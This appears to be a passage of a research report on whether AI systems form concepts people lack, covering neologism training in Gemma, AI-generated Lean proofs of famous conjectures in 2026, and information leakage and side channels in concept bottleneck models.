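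The effect is far too small for anyone to sort pictures by it. It is weaker than radiologists' rapid impressions of mammograms, which were barely reliable enough to count as a tacit concept. People may also have responded to different features from those the networks use. A change meant to make a network label a picture "cat" can contain faint traces of edges and fur, which could sway a person even if the network relied mostly on patterns that mean nothing to people.

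Part of the obstacle is that people can't see such small changes, but software can make a change of 2 steps visible by multiplying it by 20. The result usually looks like coloured static, so a person would still have to learn which patterns of static go with cats. With thousands of magnified examples and feedback, people might learn some of them, as novices learned in 45 minutes to sort images of diseased skin. If people failed to learn from the same magnified examples that a network learned from, that would be better evidence of an inaccessible concept than any of these image studies has produced.

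## What do language models and machine-written proofs show?

Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share more concepts with people than a chess program does. They also take words as input, so researchers can give a model a new word and watch how its behaviour changes.

### Training a new word

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and all its later calculations start from these lists. Adding a word means adding one more list. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model with about four billion adjustable numbers. They took 700 questions and added the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each question came with an answer that showed the concept they wanted to teach, such as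 a very short answer, and an answer typical of Gemma. Training changed only the few thousand numbers in the new word's embedding, e, to make this average as small as possible:

average of loss(question containing e, wanted answer, typical answer)

The loss falls when Gemma gives the wanted answer a higher probability, both in absolute terms and relative to the typical answer. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

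The researchers taught Gemma words for seven concepts and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training answers:

score = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in training answers − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged about 787 words, and the short training answers about 90. The word for short answers scored 105%, which corresponds to roughly 55 words per answer.

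They also asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. Gemma answered a dozen open questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into a description. The researchers then replaced the word in the prompt with this description and measured the behaviour again, a step they call plug-in evaluation. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

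| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, but a description can reproduce a behaviour without capturing the concept. The description for wrong answers called for unhelpful replies, truncated sentences or random characters. Gibberish counts as wrong, which may explain the score of 127%, but a reader of that description would not expect a plausible mistake. Gemini's role may also partly explain the descriptions' success. The researchers suspect that it detected how often Gemma's replies contained "like", regardless of what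 Gemma wrote about the word's meaning.

A trained word may matter less for stronger models. Gemma learned far less from ten examples in the prompt than from training, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well with the examples alone.

The seven concepts have plain English descriptions, which made success easy to measure. To get closer to a machine's own concept, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "likely" answers, meaning those a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. People can define this concept in a sentence but probably couldn't recognise such answers by reading them, much as they can't apply a formula for texture by eye.

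Gemma may have relied partly on brevity, since 63% of its "likely" answers were also short. When the prompt asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and the success rate for "likely" fell to 24%. The researchers cite the 4% as evidence that Gemma wasn't simply shortening its answers. But the fall to 24% suggests that brevity had helped, although having to include numbers may have made the task harder in other ways.

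In their earlier paper arguing for new words, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn a concept from Gemma. They had an older version of the model rate its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. With the new word in place of "good", Gemma rated its answers 3.8 on average when asked for "extremely good" ones and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. The researchers could see from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, which they could understand without a new concept.

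### Synonyms that only machines share

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training answers. The same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they look unrelated to a human reader but reliably change what a model does. Another, "unrivaled", made Gemma's answers more flattering and closed 25% of the corresponding gap.

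These words are weak evidence of alien concepts. "Lack" makes a model give brief answers, and people already have the concept of brevity. They didn't associate it with the word "lack", but they can quickly learn that Gemma treats the word as a request for brevity.

Some of the synonyms are less strange than they look. "Statement" scored 86% for one-sentence answers, and a statement is often one sentence. Others may reflect the word the embedding started from as much as the concept Gemma learned. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for wrong answers began as "single", and its synonyms included "small", "tiny" and "little". "Record" had no effect on the number of sentences, so not every odd noun works, but testing many random words would show how unusual "lack"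 is.

Machine-only synonyms reveal a weakness in checking explanations by their effect on a model. "Lack" passes this check reasonably well, but a person asked for a "lack" answer wouldn't know to be brief. Explanations meant for people therefore need to be tested on people. The synonyms also support the suspicion that familiar words can hide differences between human and machine concepts, as with the sentiment neuron.

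### Proofs in a language that people defined

None of these experiments required Gemma to do anything beyond human ability. AI systems did go beyond human ability in the mathematics they produced in 2026, and much of that work came with proofs that a computer had checked in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of mathematics.

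Every definition in Lean builds on earlier ones, down to a few basic rules. Every concept in a Lean proof therefore has a description in terms people laid down, although the description may be too long for anyone to use. People who understand the theorem's statement may still not understand why the proof works.

The formal statement of a theorem also needs checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but this is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Experts have checked Mathlib's definitions, but some newer theorems rest on definitions written by AI systems. For example, a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about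 5,600 lines of such definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the hardest ones. These definitions are meant to express concepts that mathematicians already have, so any mistake would be in translating those concepts into Lean.

A Lean file also records only the steps that worked, not what led the model to try them. The model could have a useful sense of which approaches are promising without that sense appearing in the proof. The definitions in a proof are only part of the evidence about a model's concepts, just as AlphaGo's moves were only part of the evidence about its value network.

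### Who has understood which proof

The best-understood results concern the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids without and with internal friction. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to help prove that this can happen in the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. After Buckmaster explained the main ideas over the phone, Terence Tao (2026) described the strategy publicly in two short posts. The strategy is to repeatedly add small, fast ripples to a flow, which the slower motion amplifies until they dominate. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, and the new work made the outside force smooth. Before the call with Tao, Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent several weeks reworking the AI's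 contribution into an acceptable form.

Three more results came out on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked them by how "digested" they were. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof of blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force. The matching proof for Navier–Stokes was "technically human-readable" but still needed a proper write-up. It followed a strategy that experts had expected, using a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then proving that an exact solution lies close by. In strategy, both the September result and the Navier–Stokes proof are new uses of known concepts.

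The least understood result was Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers a generalized version for a family of similar functions. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a full set of computer checks finished without errors the next day.

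Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein, with the help of three AI systems, had a 164-page guide ready by 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The longer guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that bound to 13 further hypotheses stated in classical language. It doesn't prove those 13, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for them.

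Tao wrote that, on a very early analysis, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. These comments suggest that the proof recombines a huge amount of known mathematics, but they don't rule out new concepts, which could lie behind some of the 13 hypotheses.

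The proof's length doesn't settle the matter, because much of the original may have been unnecessary. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, put the true length at about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. A shorter Lean proof followed within five days of the first.

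A proof can also be long because it lacks a good definition, just as the formula for an even number of switches is long without the idea of counting. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that he regards as his second-best result, yet its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. If mathematicians shorten the Riemann proof by inventing such preliminaries, the new concepts may be theirs and not Claude's.

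On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. On a cube, the shortest route along the edges between opposite corners takes three steps. The conjecture held that the longest such route on any polytope grows at a moderate (polynomial) rate with its number of dimensions and flat sides. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the disproof on the strength of its Lean certificate before looking at the proof. She could still explain what it establishes and why it matters little for software, because the result is stated in concepts that specialists already used. Kalai, who ran an online collaboration that tried to settle the question in 2010, wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), four days after the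 release, that a colleague was planning an online seminar to study the new results. It was therefore too early to say whether the proof contains a new idea.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be one people can share, follow and gain understanding from. The Riemann hypothesis is proved whichever definition of proof one prefers, but they are right that its truth is only part of what mathematicians wanted. Tao (2026) made a similar point about Navier–Stokes before anyone had solved it. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so a solution would change little in practice, and the problem mattered mainly as a source of new ideas.

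### Do the proofs go beyond inherited concepts?

In July, before any of these proofs appeared, Cao and Yang (2026) argued in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current AI systems are very good at searching and recombining but rarely decide for themselves to add a concept. They call this difficulty the "vocabulary gap", a phrase this report uses differently. They describe four levels of autonomy. Systems that generate a proof, check it and try again are on the second level, because both their language and their standard of success are fixed. No current system clearly reaches the top level.

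They also propose a test for a genuinely new concept. Across a family of problems, it has to save more than it costs:

length of the concept's definition + length of solutions using it < length of solutions without it

Suppose a definition takes ten pages and shortens each of five proofs from 30 pages to 20. The total falls from 150 pages to 110. As with a new name, the saving depends on reuse. The concept must also make it possible to solve some problems that could not be solved before with the same amount of searching. Cao and Yang treat a solution that can't be found within that limit as infinitely long, so one such problem makes the right-hand side of the inequality infinite and the comparison useless. The inequality therefore works best for problems that can be solved both with and without the concept.

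A Lean proof can contain thousands of new definitions that fail this test because only one argument uses them. The blowup results fit Cao and Yang's claim well because people supplied the broad strategies, and the Riemann proof may fit it too. Solving a famous problem doesn't by itself satisfy the second condition, which holds the amount of searching fixed. Alpöge had a new model and, according to Torres, spent months guiding it. Researchers could isolate a definition's effect by giving it to a model that had failed on related problems and checking whether the model now solves them with the same amount of searching.

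The year's results are also a lenient test of Cao and Yang's claim, because mathematicians had posed all these problems in their own terms, and a system could solve them without inventing anything useful beyond the proof. If the systems had produced definitions that other mathematicians or programs then used on different problems, that would count against the claim. The evidence so far favours Cao and Yang, but it covers only a few weeks of study.

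Their claim is weaker outside mathematics. They write that models' concepts are "inherited from the training distribution", but a concept can come from data without coming from people. The bowel cancer network responded to tumour cells beside fat although nobody had labelled them, and AlphaZero learned without human games. A system may therefore have concepts that people lack even if it cannot deliberately expand its vocabulary.

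### Does the gap grow with ability?

Some researchers expect machine concepts to converge with human ones. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most details of a thing have no effect at a distance, so any mind that deals with it will find much the same summary useful. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models are approaching a shared representation of reality. They found that as models improve, they become more similar in which things they represent as alike, even when some are trained on text and others on images.

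Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how neural networks work internally, has suggested that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because their concepts get cleaner, and then harder to understand as they surpass it, because their concepts become increasingly alien. Hewitt and colleagues also expect models' concepts to diverge from human ones. Besides the argument from superhuman skill, they cite adversarial images and cases where one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes a model's response, and they doubt that people will ever be able to reason about such phenomena.

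The two sides agree about much of the path up to human level and differ mainly about what happens beyond it. Agreement among machines doesn't settle the dispute, because machines could converge on concepts that people don't have. The word "lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, though both are Google models and may have learned it from similar data. Patterns in adversarial images also carried over from one network to another, and people didn't notice them. But AlphaZero arrived at roughly the piece values that beginners learn. Machines and people probably converge most where a task strongly rewards one way of dividing things up. Where several ways work equally well, even copies of the same program can differ when trained separately, as AlphaZero's did over the Ruy Lopez.

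The 2026 proofs don't yet show divergence. Tao's three results appeared on the same day and involved some of the same people, but they ranged from readable to almost entirely unread. Much of that difference came from how much work people put into the writing. Models trained on human mathematics would also start with human concepts, whichever side is right.

Two proofs from late November offer a better test of convergence. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant within hours of each other. Both show that no fast method exists for computing the permanent, a number calculated from a square table much like the determinant but without the minus signs. If the proofs share an idea that no mathematician had used before, that would suggest that machines can converge on a concept before people have it.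 Mathematicians could then find out how easily they can learn it.

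## What does a concept layer do with information it has no concept for?

A model with a concept layer has to reach its answers through concepts that people chose. If the right answer also depends on information those concepts don't capture, the model may get it wrong, or it may carry that information in a way that nobody reading its concept scores will notice.

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A network g turns an input x into a list of concept scores c, and a second function f, often a simple weighted sum, turns the scores into an output y:

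c = g(x), y = f(c)

In one of their two tasks, x is an X-ray of a knee, c holds ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs, and y is the severity of arthritis. In the other, x is a photograph of a bird, c holds 112 attributes such as wing colour, and y is one of 200 species. The training images come with labels for both the concepts and the answer, and joint training makes this total as small as possible:

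task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss grows when the output is wrong, and the concept loss grows when the scores differ from the concept labels. λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately, using only the concept loss to train g.

A radiologist who notices that such a model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur can correct that one score, and f then computes a new answer. The loss of accuracy looked small. With joint training, the model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and it did slightly better than the ordinary network on knees. When Koh and colleagues trained the parts separately, the error on birds was about 24%. They said joint training did better because it lets the model adjust its concepts to suit the task. Later work suggests a less welcome explanation, that the adjusted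 scores also carry information beyond the concepts they are labelled with.

### Why missing concepts limit accuracy

Two inputs with the same concept scores always get the same output, because f receives nothing else. In the language of information theory, the output can tell us no more about the right answer than c does:

I(output; answer) ≤ I(c; answer)

Here I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If c holds only the true yes-or-no values of the concepts, the best f can do is to give the most common right answer for each combination of values. Its accuracy then can't exceed

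sum over all combinations of: P(combination) × P(its most common answer)

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a set of concepts incomplete when the input still provides information about the answer after we know the true value of every concept, that is, when I(answer; input | concepts) > 0.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" if A or B holds. A is on the list and is true half the time. B has no name, is independent of A and is true 20% of the time.

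| A | B | Share of cases | Right answer | Best guess from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| False | True | 10% | Yes | No |
| False | False | 40% | No | No |

A model that is given only whether A is true can be right at most 90% of the time. One possible outcome of leaving B off the list is that the model gets the other 10% of cases wrong.

The model can avoid this loss if its score for A can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is 0.9 when A is true, 0.3 when only B is true, and 0.1 when neither is true. If f outputs "yes" for any score above 0.2, every answer is right. If we check the concept by counting scores above 0.5 as "true", the model is also always right about A, so the check doesn't reveal that information about B has leaked through the score for A.

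Joint training encourages this leak. With the usual logarithmic loss, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.3 in a tenth of cases adds only about 0.025 to the average concept loss, while access to B can lower the average task loss by 0.25. The leak therefore reduces the total loss unless λ is above about 10. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the bird data.

The missing information can also travel by a side channel, a second path z from the input to the output:

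y = f(c, z)

If z carries B, the score for A can represent only A, and the answers can all be right. But people can't interpret z because nobody has labelled it.

### The same outcomes in real models

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports all of these outcomes on one task. The models sorted small pictures of clothing and accessories into ten kinds, using eight broad concepts such as "clothes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts don't distinguish between them.

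| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best result from the true concept values | 60% |
| Two models that pass on only yes-or-no concept values | 52% and 58% |
| Ordinary concept layer with graded scores | 91% |
| Concept layer with a side channel | 92% |
| Network without a concept layer | 93% |

The ordinary concept layer beat the limit by 31 percentage points, so its scores must have carried information beyond what their labels mean. Replacing those scores with the true concept values lowered its accuracy to about the limit. Similarly, with A and B, a user who correctly reset the score to 0 whenever A was false would erase the information about B and lower accuracy from 100% to 90%.

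Researchers call a layer "hard" if it passes on only yes-or-no values and "soft" if it passes on graded scores. A hard layer leaves less room for leakage. It could still pass on information about B by marking A as true whenever B holds, but its value for A would then be wrong in 10% of cases, which an ordinary accuracy check would reveal.

A hard layer loses more accuracy when the concepts are less complete. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested models on one collection of photographs with 158 classes and 40 concepts, all parts of objects. The true concept values alone allow an accuracy of about 12%. Hard models reached 9% to 10%, soft ones 71% to 75%, and an ordinary network 77%. This difference did not show up in concept accuracy, which was 98% or 99% for all the models. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found almost no difference between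 a soft layer (67.5%) and a hard one (67.3%) on the bird photographs, where each species has a unique combination of labels.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure, used above for the clothing pictures, is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. For A and B, this is 10 percentage points. The measure does not show which score carries the extra information.

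A finer measure, concepts-task leakage or CTL, comes from Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For each concept, the version that Alshami and colleagues use is

CTL = [I(score; answer) − I(true value; answer)] / H(answer)

with negative results counted as zero. H is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, the answer is "yes" 60% of the time, so H is 0.97 bits. The true value of A removes 0.61 bits of that uncertainty and the leaky score removes all of it, so CTL is (0.97 − 0.61) / 0.97 = 0.37. A matching measure, interconcept leakage, shows how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and Chakraborti found that both measures predict well how a model will behave when people correct its concepts. Alshami and colleagues found almost no CTL in hard models, and more in soft models when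 a few broad concepts had to serve many classes.

A low CTL score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept layer and 0.0017 for an "energy-based" design. The second figure is low because that design predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so no extra information needs to pass through its concept scores. CTL also measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread over a combination of scores.

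Measuring against the true concepts also requires knowing what they are, which is hard for the bird photographs that serve as the field's standard test. The original annotators labelled each photograph separately. Koh and colleagues thought these labels too noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same labels. A crow is then labelled as having black wings even if its wings are out of view. Because each species has its own combination of labels, the concepts count as complete, and even perfect accuracy would not exceed what they allow.

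*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) examines the labels for individual photographs. These agree only about 82% of the time with the majority labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. The best classifier trained on the individual labels identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with the more than 70% commonly reported for concept models. The 37.5% is not a firm limit, because each photograph had a single annotator who sometimes made mistakes. But a model trained on the majority labels can predict every concept correctly by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes, without looking at the beak or the wings.

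The researchers found signs that this happens. They trained a model on the concepts alone and measured how well its concept scores predicted the species. Accuracy was 72% when each score was computed from the whole image and 43% when each was computed from one small patch. Training the patch model to predict the species as well raised its species accuracy to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a popular design called a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for blurring a random area. A user who looked at the beak and corrected the beak score would be changing a number that hardly depends on the beak. Margeloiu (2021) had warned of this five years earlier in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, after finding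 that concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

Leakage can make the choice of concepts irrelevant to accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got over 85% accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object with a layer whose "concepts" were random strings of letters, and again with terms from Roman law. Many recent models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of image features, and the answer as a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose the features are u and v, and the scores are u + v for "jurisprudentes" and u − v for "handle". Half the sum of the scores is u, and half the difference is v, so the output layer can recover both features, whatever the concepts are called. Putting a non-linear step between the features and the scores made accuracy depend on the choice of concepts again.

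### Measuring the use of a side channel

A side channel is at least visible in the design, but its presence doesn't show how much the model relies on it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this with the Sidechannel Independence Score, which is how often the prediction stays the same when they replace the side channel's value, z, with one that doesn't depend on the input.

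In the example with A and B, suppose z carries only B. Cutting off z changes the prediction in the 10% of cases where B holds without A, so the score is 90%. Now suppose z carries the whole answer and f ignores A. With z fixed at its average, the model always predicts "yes", which matches its normal prediction 60% of the time. Both models are always right when their side channel works, but the displayed concept affects the answer only in the first.

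Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts are sufficient. When they penalised this reliance during training, models with a flexible f learned to do without the side channel on such tasks and stayed accurate, but models with a simple f could not. For example, a weighted sum of two concepts cannot give an answer that is "yes" only when exactly one of them holds, so the model sends the combination through the side channel, even though no concept is missing.

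When concepts are missing, people have to choose between accuracy and being able to follow the model's reasons. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to ease this tradeoff by switching the side channel off at random during training, so that the model uses it only where it has to. On the clothing pictures, the side channel's output was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify, but varied for T-shirts and shirts, which they can't. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network even when the side channel was off for almost all of training.

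Removing the side channel hurts other models more. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that builds its predictions from labelled concepts, unlabelled units and a leftover term that nobody has interpreted. Removing the leftover term cut the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance, and the developers kept the term.

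### The case for letting information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want to use. The paper counts side channels as a form of leakage, and calls leakage "benign" when the model keeps the information that the concepts lack and its information about each concept is in the part that people change when they correct that concept.

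To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's errors when the true concept values replace all of its scores. In the example, the loss would move B from the score for A to z, so that correcting the score no longer erases B.

The paper tests the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. It recognised the concepts about equally well and used them in much the same way. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, while two separately trained copies of the model designed not to leak shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the overlap between the two models fell to 2.0.

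This is a reasonable response to incomplete concepts, but it doesn't make corrections safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that correcting concepts can do arbitrarily large damage even when one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other comes arbitrarily close to holding. They also tested what happens when a user corrects only some of the concepts, as most users would. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, including versions with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With that loss, in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

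The harm was usually slight, and accuracy after all the corrections was not the problem. A further penalty on any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced the share of harmful correction orders to 51.4% and the average worst setback by 93%. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is where the argument for leakage is strongest.

Another disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, so people may as well have the more accurate one. In the example, though, a model that uses only A answers "no" because A is false, which fully explains its answer. When A is false, that answer is wrong one time in five. The leaky model correctly answers "yes" in those cases but still displays "A is false". Someone who only needs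 the answer should prefer the leaky model. Someone who has to check the reasoning case by case, such as a doctor deciding whether to overrule it, needs the model that uses only A, or one that reports when its side channel changed the answer.

### Something is missing, but what?

None of these measures depends on why B has no label. The 10 percentage points, the CTL of 0.37 and the independence score of 90% would be the same whether B were unnamed, tacit, beyond human grasp or just an ordinary concept that somebody had left off the list.

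In the experiments, the missing information is usually something people can name. Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the bird concepts, and Verghese and colleagues used 50 of 312 at a time. With the clothing pictures, Kalampalikis and colleagues added three labels for the season in which a garment is worn. This raised the limit from 60% to 100%, and the two hard models improved from 52% and 58% to about 91%. Everyday words could therefore have described everything the ordinary layer had been leaking. The network may not have used the idea of seasons, though, since some other difference between shirts and T-shirts would have worked as well.

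The extra information may not be a concept. It can come from mistakes in the labels, as with some of the birds, from a camera fault, or from an f too simple to combine its concepts. A designer who sees a large leak therefore knows that the listed concepts don't account for the model's accuracy, but not whether to look for a better word, collect examples, or leave room for something nobody can label.

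The leak gives researchers a way to start studying B. They can collect pictures in which A is false, separate those where A's score is 0.3 from those where it is 0.1, and use the two sets to test whether people can learn B and then teach it in words.

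## What does each kind of gap call for in the design of a concept layer?

A designer who has traced a leak to a missing concept B still has to decide what to do with B. People use a concept layer to read the model's reasons from the concept scores and to correct a wrong score by hand to get a better answer. Whether they can do either with B depends on why B had no label.

### An unnamed concept gets its own unit

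If a description is enough to teach B, the designer can treat B like any other concept. Someone writes the description, newcomers use it to sort new cases, annotators label the training data, and the designer adds a unit for it to the model. Pathologists have already defined contact between tumour cells and fat in writing, so they could do this now. Both uses of the layer then work normally, and a pathologist who reads that the model found such contact can look at the slide and overrule the model.

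Designers can use the leak to check the description. In the earlier example, a model that knows only A can be right at most 90% of the time. Suppose the written description catches 70% of the cases of B, with no false alarms. Adding a unit based on that description raises the limit to 97%. If the model still gets everything right, it must be encoding the rest of B somewhere else, so the description needs more work.

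Naming a unit that the model has already learned without labels takes less work, because nobody has to relabel the data or retrain the model. But the name is accurate only if somebody has guessed correctly what the unit responds to, and it needs the same test on people.

### A tacit concept needs examples and practised raters

Annotators can label a tacit concept too, provided they have first learned it from examples. The unit's definition is then a set of prototypes together with the verdicts of trained raters. If the concept is hard to apply consistently, several raters have to judge each case. Radiologists' half-second impressions of mammograms, for instance, agreed at only 0.31 on a scale where 0.75 counts as good. If r is the agreement between single raters and their errors are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

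k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If raters' scores correlate with each other at r = 0.31, it takes seven raters to get the reliability of their average score above 0.75. Their skill may also fade, as it did for novices who learned to judge mammograms, so the designer has to keep testing them on cases with known answers.

A written label on such a unit will mislead readers, because they will go by its words. Annotators who work from the description alone may do little better than guess, as the newcomers did with feature B in the earlier worked example. A larger team won't help, because everyone follows the same description and the majority vote will reflect what its words mean. The unit then learns the description instead of the tacit concept, which leaks through other scores again. Labeling the unit with a neutral code and a few prototypes is safer than using a phrase such as "suspicious texture".

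An untrained reader can learn from the score only that the case resembles the prototypes. Correcting the score takes training, and sometimes training isn't enough. After a short lesson, people could pick the man's retina out of a pair 66% of the time, compared with 97% for the best network. If their errors were independent, the network would be right in 94% of disagreements, so letting these people overrule it would add more errors than it corrected. The same is true of any concept that a superhuman system applies better than people do, whether or not people have a word for it.

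### An inaccessible concept needs checks from outside

If nobody can learn B, nobody can supply labels for it. The designer can use a hard layer and accept that the model will be wrong where B matters, or keep a side channel for B and check the system in a way that doesn't depend on understanding B.

One such check is to flag the cases where the side channel changed the answer that the labelled concepts alone would have given, and to compare those answers with the truth. If researchers check 300 flagged answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among such cases is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This assumes that later cases resemble the ones they checked. Mathematics has a much stronger check, because Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands. An unexplained channel is hardest to justify where researchers learn the truth late or never, and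 there a less accurate model without the channel may be the better choice.

With a side channel, people can read only part of the model's reasons. The display can show that something unlabelled changed the answer, but not what it was. People can correct the labelled concepts but not the channel, which may still move the model towards the old answer. Since nobody can prove that a concept is inaccessible, the cases the display flags are worth keeping for another attempt to teach it.

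### Steerling-8B

Designers usually have to deal with all three kinds at once, without knowing which is which. The company Guide Labs gave the missing concepts a place of their own in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. It released the model in February 2026 and described the full design in August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling writes by filling in blocks of 64 blanked-out tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, 32 layers of computation produce a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, which the model splits into three parts:

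hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each of the 33,732 labelled concepts has its own direction. The known part is the sum of the directions of the 32 most active concepts, weighted by how active they are. The unknown part is the same kind of sum over the 128 most active of 101,196 units that the model learned without labels. The residual is the rest of the hidden state. The score for each possible token is a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each of the three parts.

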